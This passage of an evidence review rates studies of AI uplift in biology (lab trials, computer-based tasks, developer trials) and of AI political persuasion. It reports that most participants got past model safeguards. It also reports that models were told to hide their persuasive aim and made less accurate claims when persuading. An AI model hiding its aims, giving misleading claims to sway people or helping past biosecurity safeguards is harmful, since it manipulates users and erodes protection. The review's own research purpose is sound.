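The outcome also differs from the one policymakers care about. Participants were given all the equipment and materials, which someone making a real attempt would first have to obtain. The cloning task was simpler than ordinary cloning, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. According to Active Site, the virus was easier to make than influenza. It is unclear whether these simplifications made AI look more or less useful. AI might help a good deal with planning and buying, which the trial left out, or a novice might fail at those stages with or without it.

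Uplift through the ordinary product might be smaller than in the trial, because the trial's models had no safety classifiers and most members of the public would face them. On balance, though, the newer models seem likely to matter most, and they make a large gain more plausible than it was in 2025. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that novices have already shown much larger gains on biology tasks done entirely at a computer.

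#### Whether novices are the right people to study

Some critics argue that the trial studied the wrong people. Trained biologists know what to ask an AI model and can recognise a bad answer, so they will benefit from a better model before novices do. Governments that wait for novices to succeed in trials will learn late that the models are dangerous. Past attackers also had training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had scientists among its members, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

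Hong and colleagues provide some support for this argument. They suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to judge a model's answers, and that this could explain why AI has sped up trained researchers in other studies. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain the most. They ask more precise questions than novices, while specialists in the relevant field would mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. If so, people with basic training are a greater worry than either the novices in this trial or the world's leading virologists.

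One reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one person in a million would want to cause mass death. That makes 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among the roughly 200,000 with doctorates in biology, so even a small uplift for novices could matter more than a large one for experts. The critics answer that each expert attempt is far more likely to succeed and would do more damage, and that their concern includes the many people who have some training but no doctorate. The illustration can't settle this, because nobody has measured how much more likely an expert is to succeed.

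Another reply is that novices are easier to study because their lack of skill makes them fairly similar to one another. A new postdoctoral researcher and a professor with 20 years in virology are both experts but would perform very differently. Researchers could get round this by comparing each expert's performance on matched tasks with and without AI. Righetti accepts the underlying point and wants pilot studies of expert uplift to start now. He expects them to be much harder to run, since experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

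The trial has only one weak piece of evidence on the question. At cell culture, participants with more biology experience did not gain more from AI than the others, and the estimate suggested that the least experienced gained slightly more. But everyone in the trial was a novice, and the interval was wide. The objection therefore limits the trial's scope but does not undermine its findings. The trial provides no basis for rating any claim about trained people.

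#### The policy rating

For novices, the claim that current AI adds less than 15 points loses two levels of certainty for indirectness, mainly because the models have changed so much and also because the tasks were only parts of the real work. Sound trials of covid-19 antibodies became similarly indirect evidence when the omicron variants appeared. The claim loses another level for imprecision, although the trial's original question did not. The trial's upper limit on AI's benefit is low because so few controls finished. If 12% of people could complete the work with the internet alone, as the median forecaster expected, a risk ratio at the top of the interval would add 19 points. People with more than eight weeks might well reach that 12% rate.

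| | AI raises completion of all three core tasks | AI adds less than 21.6 points to completion | AI raises success at cell culture | For policy: current AI adds less than 15 points to a novice's chance of real-world success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | High | High | High | High |
| Risk of bias | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Imprecision | −3 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Inconsistency | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Indirectness | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
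| Publication bias | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Certainty | Very low | High | Moderate | Very low |

In August 2025, when the same models were still current, the policy claim would have lost only one level for indirectness and been rated low. The forecasters' reactions are consistent with a rating around that level. After Parry and colleagues told them the results, 65 of the 77 re-estimated the risk of a major outbreak caused by people in 2028, defined as one with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their median estimate was higher, at 0.7%, when they were asked to imagine a repeat of the trial with a large uplift, in which 25% of the AI group finished against 5% of controls.

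They didn't expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts may be too low, since AI has tended to improve on benchmarks faster than most forecasters expected. Repeating the trial with current models would replace the forecasts with data. In his METR post, Righetti proposes running such trials about every six months. The first one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but he says most of the cost is fixed and adding another AI model for the same participants is straightforward.

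## Biology trials run on computers, and the smallest laboratory trials

Active Site's trial needed a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks of its participants' time. Most researchers who study AI uplift in biology instead ask people to answer questions or write plans at a computer, some with AI and some without, and then score the text. The most striking result of this kind appeared in the same month as Active Site's. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone. ("In silico" means on a computer.) Most of the paper's researchers worked at Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, or at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit.

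### Two groups of novices, assigned in two ways

The study's 57 participants all described themselves as biology novices. Ten of them, mostly from fields such as English, psychology and film, spent two months answering six sets of short questions, 206 in all, on subjects such as laboratory troubleshooting and human pathogens. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. They worked on two sets of longer coding and design tasks, and most did only one task each.

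Everyone could search the internet. In the AI condition, participants could also choose among several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compare their answers. Claude Opus 4 was added halfway through, but only 11% of participants used it. Active Site's participants had a similar range of models, but without the safety filters.

Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned the 47 programmers to a condition and a task. They don't explain how they drew the assignments or whether anyone could foresee them. The ten people who answered the short questions each alternated, doing one task with AI and the next without, and were not randomized.

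Alternation makes each person their own comparison, so an unusually able participant raises the scores in both conditions, and practice over the two months helps both about equally. But everyone can predict the next condition, which concealed assignment would prevent. Participants took their next question from a shared spreadsheet, so someone who knew that an AI turn was coming could have saved a hard question for it or made less effort on the turn before. The researchers sent people to whichever question set had the fewest completed tasks, which left little room for this but did not rule it out.

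Active Site's study was a randomized controlled trial, but Zhang and colleagues randomized only the coding and design tasks. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two studies, calls both randomized controlled trials. GRADE users would normally start the randomized tasks at high certainty and the alternated questions at low. The figure of 4.16 pools the two and starts at low because it probably depends mainly on the alternated questions. Two people answered most of those questions, giving several hundred answers, while only about 15 people attempted each of the four longer tasks.

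### Controls, dropouts and scoring

The researchers told controls not to use AI and to search with a setting that hides AI summaries. Their platform logged every query to its models, so they could have detected a control using AI there, but not one who opened a chatbot elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues argue that the people answering written questions had little reason to cheat, because most were staff working in person for an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. Any cheating would have raised the control scores and narrowed the gap, so it can't explain the gain.

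The lack of blinding could have widened the gap. Participants were paid by the hour with no bonus, so those struggling without AI had little reason to try hard. Participants could also stop once they judged that they had made no progress since the last half-hourly checkpoint. After each control task, a questionnaire asked which obstacles they suspected an AI could have helped with. This repeatedly exposed the ten participants who alternated between conditions to the researchers' hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants' expectations may have biased the result.

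Giving up early probably lowered the controls' scores only slightly, because those scores barely moved from one checkpoint to the next, while scores with AI rose on most question sets. The flat scores could also be a sign of half-hearted work, but poor effort is unlikely to explain a threefold difference on questions that the models could often answer unaided.

Attrition is harder to judge, because Zhang and colleagues don't report how many people left or how many tasks went unfinished. Their participant counts are also hard to reconcile, since one table describes 57 people but its percentages fit groups of 77 with AI and 68 without. They may have counted each person once for every question set they worked on.

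The same table is the source of the widely repeated finding that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. An AI model searched the participants' notes for complaints about safeguards and found none in 89.6% of cases, but people may have had trouble without mentioning it. The table also records AI refusals for 22% of the controls, who were not supposed to use AI, so either the coding is unreliable or some controls used it anyway.

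Scoring is a stronger part of the study. Most of the short questions had a fixed answer key, which leaves little room for scorer bias. On several sets, participants had to pick every correct statement from a list of four to ten, and one mistake made the whole answer wrong. The staff who ran the sessions didn't have the answers, except those to two sets that were already public. The longest design task needed a marking scheme, and Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the markers knew who had used AI.

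### The size of the gain

The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 5% chance has odds of 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which is a probability of 18%. Zhang and colleagues report a rise from about 5% correct to over 17%. Novices with AI were about three and a half times as likely to answer correctly. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, which corresponds to 12% to 27% correct. AI added about 130 correct answers per 1,000, with an interval from 72 to 216.

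The gain varied a good deal between tasks:

| Task | Assignment | Average score, internet only | Average score, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Alternated | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human pathogens | Alternated | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Coding task with the largest gain | Random | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long virology design task | Random | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Results on the randomized tasks were more mixed than the pooled figure suggests. AI helped on two of the three coding tasks, and nobody in either group scored on the third. On the design task, which allowed up to 13 hours, the AI group did slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues suspect this happened because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. They also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions, and dropped the criteria for it when they marked the last part. If handing out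 the paper does explain the result, much of AI's benefit on the other tasks came from finding information quickly, and that benefit may shrink when people have weeks to search.

Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. The models alone often scored higher than novices using them. On the fourth set, which covered general molecular biology, novices with AI averaged 25.3%, experts 32.5% and the models alone 49.2%.

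For the question as tested, the claim is that AI raises novices' scores on these tasks. The evidence starts at low certainty and gains a level because the effect is large, with even the lower end of the interval more than double the control rate. It then loses a level for imprecision because ten people gave most of the answers, which leaves the certainty low. A rater who treated alternation as a flawed form of randomization would start at high, deduct one level for risk of bias and one for imprecision, and also finish at low.

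Other raters could reasonably choose very low or moderate. Many GRADE users won't raise a rating that they also had reason to lower, so they would rate this one very low. The case for moderate is that the models alone averaged 41% on the pathogen questions, against 10% for the controls, so a novice who simply copied the models' answers would have scored much higher.

### A written answer in place of the work

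Policymakers want to know what a novice can do, and trials run on computers measure correct answers as a substitute for that. A substitute outcome is useful if whatever improves it also improves the outcome that matters. Medical researchers can sometimes check this by comparing many trials that measured both. Biology uplift has almost no such trials, and the little evidence that exists is discouraging.

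In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI averaged 27.7% on the virology troubleshooting questions, while expert virologists averaged 22.2%. Few people would conclude that the novices could outperform virologists in the laboratory. An expert's score is evidence of practical skill because the expert learned the answers through years of practice. Novices can get answers from an AI model without that practice, so their scores are little evidence of their own skill.

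The policy claim is that current AI raises a novice's chance of succeeding at the practical work by at least 15 percentage points, the same threshold as in the laboratory trial. It loses two levels for indirectness, because written answers are a distant substitute for practical work and the models are more than a year old. The rating is very low.

### Inconsistency, or two questions?

Hong and colleagues found no gain from AI in their main outcome, while Zhang and colleagues found a large one. Both compared novices who had mid-2025 models with novices who had only the internet. If they had also measured the same outcome, GRADE users would call the disagreement inconsistency and lower the rating. But Hong's team measured finished laboratory work and Zhang's measured answers, so the results belong in separate ratings. *From Protocol to Pipette* likewise describes the studies as "complementary,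 measuring different things". On this reading, AI is removing the intellectual obstacles to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones.

That explanation is incomplete, because AI also failed at a purely intellectual part of the laboratory trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) used the chat logs and notebooks of Active Site's AI group to study a step in the cloning task that needed no laboratory skill, choosing the right materials from a list of 17. Active Site had recorded that 56 of the 60 people who requested materials asked for the correct ones, but many of them had also asked for wrong ones and then used those. In their final attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials and four more used the right materials with the wrong method. Of the 29 who could still have succeeded, 12 did.

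Hands-on success may therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% (12 of 56) in the original count. It may also have been lower, since Rodriguez and colleagues can't know whether the other 31 would have succeeded with better advice.

This is compatible with the large gain on written questions. On the pooled estimate, novices with AI still got more than four in five questions wrong, and when they said they were 100% certain, they were right only about 45% of the time. Confident mistakes can matter more in a laboratory, where a single one can use up a week, than on a test that gives credit for each correct answer.

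Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. They think a new trial could find more uplift. Their evidence is again about the quality of written advice. It is a good reason to repeat the laboratory trial, but it doesn't show how much novices would gain. SecureBio, which worked on the reanalysis with the research institute RAND, also took part in Zhang and colleagues' study.

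### Ten people at Los Alamos

Hands-on studies before Active Site's were rare, and Hong and colleagues describe them as very small, very short or both. They cite one by Anthropic and one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes the Los Alamos pilot, which recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. It randomly assigned five to use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model and five to use the internet alone. The task was a common, harmless procedure that took three days, and each person could try it twice.

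On the first attempt, three of the five AI users completed all three days, compared with one of the five controls. After two attempts, four AI users and three controls had finished. The researchers defined success as an instrument detecting the intended product in the finished sample, which happened for three AI users and two controls. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to AI half the time. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a sympathetic commentary, calls the direction of the results "suggestive", but it relies on the first attempts, where the gap was widest.

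With five people per group, only a split as lopsided as five to one or four to none would reach the usual standard of statistical significance. The design also made the comparison less clear, because both groups had a human adviser, which a novice working alone would not have. When participants said they were stuck, an expert offered help, for example in writing another prompt, and gave brief guidance before a second attempt. OpenAI provided access to the models, and the laboratory's own research programme paid for the study.

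### The case for description over power

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical power, and they don't claim to have shown that AI helps. In their view, formal hypothesis tests don't make sense because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. They add that regulators don't yet face a "go/no-go" decision that needs one unambiguous answer. The team would rather have a detailed record of where novices go wrong and how they use the AI, with observations of behaviour counting as much as the numbers.

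Their own study supports part of this case. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and sound, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. Even a small sample can establish that this happened, and it suggests that developers could, as a safeguard, have models refuse to give instructions for operating particular laboratory equipment. The later version, o1, largely avoided the error, but some participants said its long answers slowed them down.

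The argument is weaker as a reason to give up on comparison. Differences between people are the reason for randomizing, and the usual remedy for large differences is a larger sample. The researchers concede that a larger study is better, all else being equal, and their rule of thumb for its size is one divided by the probability that a determined attacker would give up on the AI after a failure. If that probability is 1%, the AI group should have at least 100 people, so that the study can detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But how often people give up is not the same as how often AI helps them succeed. Even if the two rates were equal, a group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of including at least one such success.

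Some decisions about AI are also already close to yes-or-no choices. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's trials with novices contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level. A company that sets thresholds for such decisions needs to estimate the size of the effect, even if it also learns a lot from watching people work.

GRADE suits this disagreement fairly well because it doesn't depend on a significance test and can rate a trial of any size. The rating reflects how little we can learn from a small trial about the size of an effect, but the trial's observations remain useful for other purposes. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, similarly says that small studies can be informative but warns evaluators not to overstate their findings.

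Evidence from the Los Alamos trial starts at high certainty because the trial was randomized. The claim that AI raises completion loses one level for the expert help and three for imprecision, since the interval for the risk ratio runs from well under 0.5 to more than 5. That makes its certainty very low, GRADE's lowest rating, so indirectness can't lower the rating of the policy claim any further.

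| | Zhang and colleagues: AI raises scores on these tasks | Zhang and colleagues, for policy: current AI adds at least 15 points to a novice's chance of practical success | Los Alamos: AI raises completion of the task | Los Alamos, for policy: current AI adds at least 15 points to a novice's chance of practical success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Low | Low | High | High |
| Risk of bias | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
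| Imprecision | −1 | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| Inconsistency | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Indirectness | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Publication bias | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large effect | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Certainty | Low | Very low | Very low | Very low |

Active Site's later, larger trial supports some of the pilot's practical advice. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a task into independent stages, so that a person who fails one can still attempt the next. Active Site's trial didn't fully do this, which reduced the number of people who could attempt virus production. The pilot's recommendation to choose a task that almost no one in the control group can finish is riskier, because low completion in both groups left Active Site's trial with too little statistical power.

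### Planning studies and the developers' own trials

The first studies of this kind, in 2024, tested whether AI helped people plan a biological attack on paper. RAND had 36 experts, students and novices write plans using either the internet alone or the internet and one of two publicly available models. Scores were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other, and neither difference was significant. The models' refusals also hindered participants. OpenAI tested a research version of GPT-4 that refused less, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a 10-point scale of accuracy, AI raised the experts' scores by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies are too old to be strong evidence about current models, but OpenAI's results are an early sign that trained people may gain more than beginners.

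Developers now run similar trials before releasing a model and summarize them in the system card published with it. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that novices using Claude wrote somewhat better plans than controls, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Its later trials also enrolled biologists with doctorates, and those using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as controls on a written virology task. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview with 33 such biologists, the AI group earned about 64% of the available marks and the controls 37%, but the judges considered none of the plans fully workable.

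Besides a ratio such as 1.97, a GRADE rating requires the number of people in each group, how they were assigned, how many were lost, the confidence interval, and whether the judges knew who had used AI. Zhang and colleagues describe the samples in earlier uplift studies as extremely small, such as 8 to 10 participants. Even a flawless trial of that size would need a very large effect to reach low certainty on a written outcome, and its policy rating would be very low. Meta's trial can't be rated because the Llama 4 documentation mentions a novice uplift study but gives no results.

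Small trials run by a manufacturer usually raise suspicion of publication bias, but here it is hard to guess which way the bias would run. A developer has a commercial reason to prefer a finding of little uplift, yet Anthropic has published gains that led it to tighten its own safeguards. Developers also weigh these trials alongside other evidence. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic draws on a range of evaluations to conclude that the model could help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with creating new ones, because its weaknesses limit how far it can replace scarce human experts.

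By May 2026, at least nine published studies had compared people with and without AI on biology tasks, not counting Meta's trial or Anthropic's novice trial of Claude Opus 4. Because RAND and OpenAI each enrolled people with different levels of training, the nine studies yield eleven results. Only the study by Zhang and colleagues and Anthropic's 2026 trial with biologists reported clear overall gains, and both measured written work. In at least one study, by MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, graduate-trained biologists with AI did slightly worse than those without it at predicting the consequences of an unfamiliar biological hazard. This was partly because invented facts misled them, though the difference could easily have been chance.

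Reviewers couldn't sensibly average these results, because most teams wrote their own tasks and scoring scales. All the results for trained biologists come from written tasks, and no published trial has compared trained people with and without AI in a laboratory, although many biosecurity researchers see the greatest danger there.

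## Experiments on whether AI conversations change political attitudes and actions

Governments and researchers worry that chatbots could sway elections, because one persuasive AI model can hold millions of conversations at once. Part of this fear is easy to test, since a conversation takes minutes and needs no laboratory. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), usually known as *Levers*, describes three experiments with 76,977 participants, about 500 times as many as in Active Site's trial.

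Unlike biology researchers, persuasion researchers can recruit more than enough people, but they usually record only what participants say about a policy a few minutes after talking to the AI. Governments want to know how people will vote weeks later.

### How the *Levers* experiments worked

The researchers came from the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they recruited UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. The three experiments had 29,560, 27,605 and 19,812 participants with usable answers. Many people took part more than once, so there were 42,357 different people in total.

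Each participant received a randomly chosen political issue, such as whether the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They answered three questions about the policy on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. A computer then assigned them to a group. Most had a text conversation with an AI model that the researchers had told to argue for one side of the issue. They had to exchange at least two turns and could continue for up to ten. Immediately afterwards, they answered the same three questions again.

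Most people in the control group also talked to an AI, but about a harmless topic such as cats and dogs or working from home. In the first experiment, a fifth of the controls read a non-political message instead. Because controls also answered the questions twice and usually chatted with an AI, any change that comes from repeating the questions or enjoying the chat should appear in both groups.

The researchers also randomized which of 19 models a participant talked to, which of eight persuasion strategies the model used, and whether it knew the participant's opinions. Comparing so many versions required a huge sample, but the control groups were much smaller than the total suggests. The researchers assigned 20% of participants to the control group in the first experiment and only 5% in each of the other two, or roughly 1,400 and 1,000 people.

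| Model | Experiment | Shift compared with controls, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B, a very small open model | First | 1.2 (0.0 to 2.5) |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | First | 8.4 (7.9 to 8.9) |
| Grok-3 | Third | 9.1 (7.9 to 10.2) |
| GPT-4.5 | Third | 10.5 (9.7 to 11.4) |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | Third | 11.8 (11.0 to 12.6) |

The average shift across all versions was 9.4 points. Hackenburg and Tappin's team estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and strategy would move people 15.9 points on average, and those initially opposed 26.1 points.

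The most persuasive strategy was to argue with facts, or claims that sounded like facts. Models told to argue with information moved people's opinions 2.3 points more than models simply told to be persuasive. Access to the participant's opinions added only 0.4 points. The more claims a model made, the less accurate they tended to be. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, an AI fact-checker rated 62% of its claims accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

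### A conversation against a written message

Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by the same AI model instead of talking to it. In the first experiment, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further than the message did (interval 1.45 to 4.43). In the third, the difference with GPT-4.5 was 3.60 points (2.55 to 4.65). The messages moved people between 6 and 7 points, so conversations were about 50% more effective.

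The researchers contacted people from the first experiment again after a month. Participants had held two conversations in that experiment, on different issues, and the analysis includes only people who answered both times:

| | Shift straight afterwards | Shift after one month (95% interval) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First conversation with GPT-4o | 8.8 | 3.2 (2.1 to 4.2) | 36% |
| Second conversation with GPT-4o | 9.0 | 3.8 (2.9 to 4.6) | 42% |
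| Written message | 6.1 | 3.0 (1.5 to 4.5) | 50% |

Some of the effect clearly lasted, but the advantage of conversation over reading a message fell from nearly 3 points to 0.2. The interval around the message's effect is wide, so a modest advantage could have remained. Still, this evidence gives a campaign that wants to change opinions for a month little reason to prefer a conversation to a well-written message.

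The debrief may have made the effect fade faster. After the last questions, the researchers told participants that the AI had been designed to persuade them and encouraged them to think about how it might have changed their views. A political campaign would not do this. But the researchers had also asked participants to write down why their attitude had changed, which might have made the change last longer.

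### What participants knew, and answering to please

The consent form told participants that they might talk to an AI model, but not that the model would try to change their minds, and the researchers instructed the models to hide this aim. Hiding the aim is the closest thing to blinding in a persuasion trial, but it probably didn't work well. Participants rated a policy, argued about it for nine minutes with a partner who always took the same side, and then saw the same questions again, so they could easily guess what the researchers were looking for.

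This matters because some people give the answer they think a researcher wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. A cooperative participant might move the slider 5 points towards the AI's side out of politeness, without changing their mind. Comparison with the neutral chat does not remove this bias, because a conversation about cats gives participants no hint of which way to move on net zero. The bias would therefore inflate the difference between the groups.

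Results for the weakest models give a rough idea of how much of the measured shift could be politeness. People who talked to Qwen1.5-0.5B went through the same procedure, with the same repeated questions, but moved only 1.2 points more than the controls. If that entire shift was politeness, and its true size was at the top of its interval, about 2.5 points, then GPT-4o's 8.4 points in the same experiment would shrink to about 6.

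This check may underestimate the effect of politeness. A very small model may have argued so badly that participants never noticed which side it was on, and people may feel more obliged to concede to a good argument than to a poor one. With a strong model, politeness could add more than 2.5 points, but it would have to add several times that much to explain the whole effect.

The difference between two persuasive conditions is less susceptible to this bias, because participants in both have a similar reason to be polite. The evidence that a conversation persuades more than a message is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much either one persuades.

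### Who dropped out

Before assigning participants to groups, the researchers excluded anyone who failed a short writing test. People wrote what they would change about the world, and the researchers used an AI model to check whether each answer made sense. Excluding people before assignment can't bias the comparison between groups, but it left participants who were more willing to write and pay attention than the general public.

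Between 1.7% and 3.5% of people left after assignment but before giving their final answers, and the rate varied somewhat between conditions. The results barely changed when the researchers assumed that everyone who left had kept their original opinion. For example, the effect of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 11.8 to 11.5 points. Even if 3.5% of people had left because the AI annoyed them, and each had moved 50 points against its position, an average shift of 8.4 points would fall by only about 2.

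Many more participants were missing at one month. The standard error, a measure of uncertainty that shrinks with the square root of the sample size, gives a rough estimate of how many. For the immediate effect of GPT-4o, it is 0.26 points among everyone in the first experiment and 0.39 among those who also answered a month later, which suggests that the one-month analysis includes fewer than half of the relevant participants. Those who returned had moved 8.8 points straight after the conversation, close to the 8.4 for everyone, so they were not unusually easy to persuade. Their later opinions may still have differed from those of people who did not return. For instance, people who had become interested in the issue might be more likely both to answer a second survey and to keep their new opinion.

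### From opinions to signatures

An attitude score is a surrogate outcome, like the written answers in the biology trials. It is an easily measured result used in place of the one that matters. Researchers must measure both to find out how well the first stands in for the second.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) did this in two preregistered experiments with 14,779 UK adults, also from Prolific. Participants talked to a current AI model, such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6, which tried to get them to sign one of several real petitions on causes including electoral reform, pig farming and facial recognition. The models again hid their purpose. About a fifth of participants were controls, who instead had a neutral chat about topics such as recycling or antibiotics.

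Participants could then sign the petition on a separate page by entering their name and email address and agreeing to receive emails from the organization behind it. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant completed every step. They also let participants send money to the organization, and measured support for the petition before and after the conversation.

The AI conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, which had 8,000 people, and by 19.7 points in the second, which had 9,950. Given the size of the groups, the 95% intervals can't extend more than about 3 points either side of these figures.

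Effects on money were smaller. People in the first experiment gave 8 pence more of a bonus worth between 50 pence and £4. They were also 11.3 points more likely to leave money with the petition's organization when offered the chance to switch it to another charity, and people in the second experiment were 6.1 points more likely to choose that organization. When people could click a screen up to 100 times to raise money, they made only 2.3 extra clicks, and that result depended on a single petition about child poverty. In a separate experiment reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI raised more in real donations than professional canvassers did, by 14.7 points of a £1 bonus.

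After assignment, 4.9% of participants in the first experiment and 3.6% in the second dropped out or failed an attention check. Assuming these losses were spread evenly between the groups, the effects would still be about 7 and 15 points even if every missing control participant would have signed and no missing participant in the AI group would have.

#### Did the shift in opinion predict the signatures?

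The researchers compared how different versions of the AI affected opinions and signing. The first experiment had 15 versions, combining five models with three kinds of instruction. The second had eight, one for each persuasion strategy. If attitudes were a good surrogate for signing, the versions that changed opinions most would also have produced the most signatures.

They found almost no relationship, with a correlation (on a scale from −1 to 1) of 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second. These figures are weak evidence because they are based on only 15 and eight data points, respectively. The true correlation could lie anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5 in the first experiment and between −0.6 and 0.8 in the second, so both results are compatible with a moderately useful surrogate.

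Telling the AI to provide facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The best strategy for getting signatures let the AI combine several techniques, such as asking for a series of small commitments, and raised signing by 23.7 points. Some strategies produced no significant change in opinion, but they all increased signing.

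Hackenburg and Hewitt's team suggest that changing minds and getting people to act are separate processes. Opinions moved mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who did. An AI can get a supporter who has never got round to signing to do so without changing their opinion. A trial that measures only attitudes would miss this effect. It would also count a move from 20 to 35 on the scale, even though someone at 35 is still opposed and unlikely to sign.

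Signing a petition is itself a surrogate for the actions that worry governments most. It is free, takes a minute and happens inside a survey, where a participant might sign to please the researcher. That is less likely when signing involves giving a real name and accepting future emails than when a participant only moves a slider, but signing still demands much less than voting or protesting.

### Voting intentions in three elections

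*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports preregistered experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The US experiment had more than 2,000 participants, according to Scientific American. The AI argued for one of the two leading candidates, chosen at random, and participants said before and after the conversation how they would vote if the election were held that day.

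| Election | Candidate the AI supported | Increase in share choosing that candidate, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 (1.8 to 4.4) |
| | Donald Trump | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 (5.1 to 11.8) |
| | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 (6.7 to 12.9) |
| Poland, 2025, first round | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 (4.5 to 14.4) |
| | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 (2.2 to 10.3) |

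The comparison group talked to an AI that argued for the rival candidate, so each figure combines the effects of persuasion in both directions. A comparison with a neutral chat would have given smaller differences. When Lin and colleagues compared people's answers before and after the conversation, support for Harris rose by 2.1 points among those who heard the case for her, and support for Trump rose by 1.4 points among those who heard the case for him. The US analysis of vote choice was also exploratory, because the researchers had not registered it in advance.

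Effects on people's stated likelihood of voting were less consistent. In the US, supporters who heard the case for their own candidate rated themselves about 2 points more likely to vote than those who heard the case for the rival. In Canada there was no clear effect overall. In Poland the AI raised stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points among Trzaskowski supporters but had no measurable effect among Nawrocki supporters.

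Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants in these experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. This makes polite answers easier to give, but the Canadian results again suggest that politeness is not the main cause of the change in attitudes. Support for Poilievre rose by 7.2 points after the conversation when the AI could use facts, and by 2.5 points when the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence, although participants knew just as much about its purpose in both cases.

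#### Do the trials disagree?

The effects are in the same direction in all the trials, so a GRADE user has no reason to rate down for inconsistency if the claim is that AI conversations have some effect on political opinions or choices. But the effects differ in size, so whether to rate down depends on the size of effect claimed. If the claim is that AI raises a candidate's support by at least 5 points, the US estimates are well below that and most of the Canadian and Polish estimates are above it, which would be a good reason to lower the rating.

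Voters' prior knowledge of the candidates may explain the difference. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about, and few Americans had much left to learn about Trump. Nobody has tested this explanation across the three elections, so the difference remains partly unexplained.

The agreement between the trials is also weaker evidence than it would be if unconnected teams had run them. Hause Lin and David Rand worked on both the *Levers* study and the election experiments, and Kobi Hackenburg led both the *Levers* and the petition studies. These researchers preregistered their work and share much of their data and code, but a group with different methods and habits is more likely to catch a shared mistake.

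### What tens of thousands of participants can and can't fix

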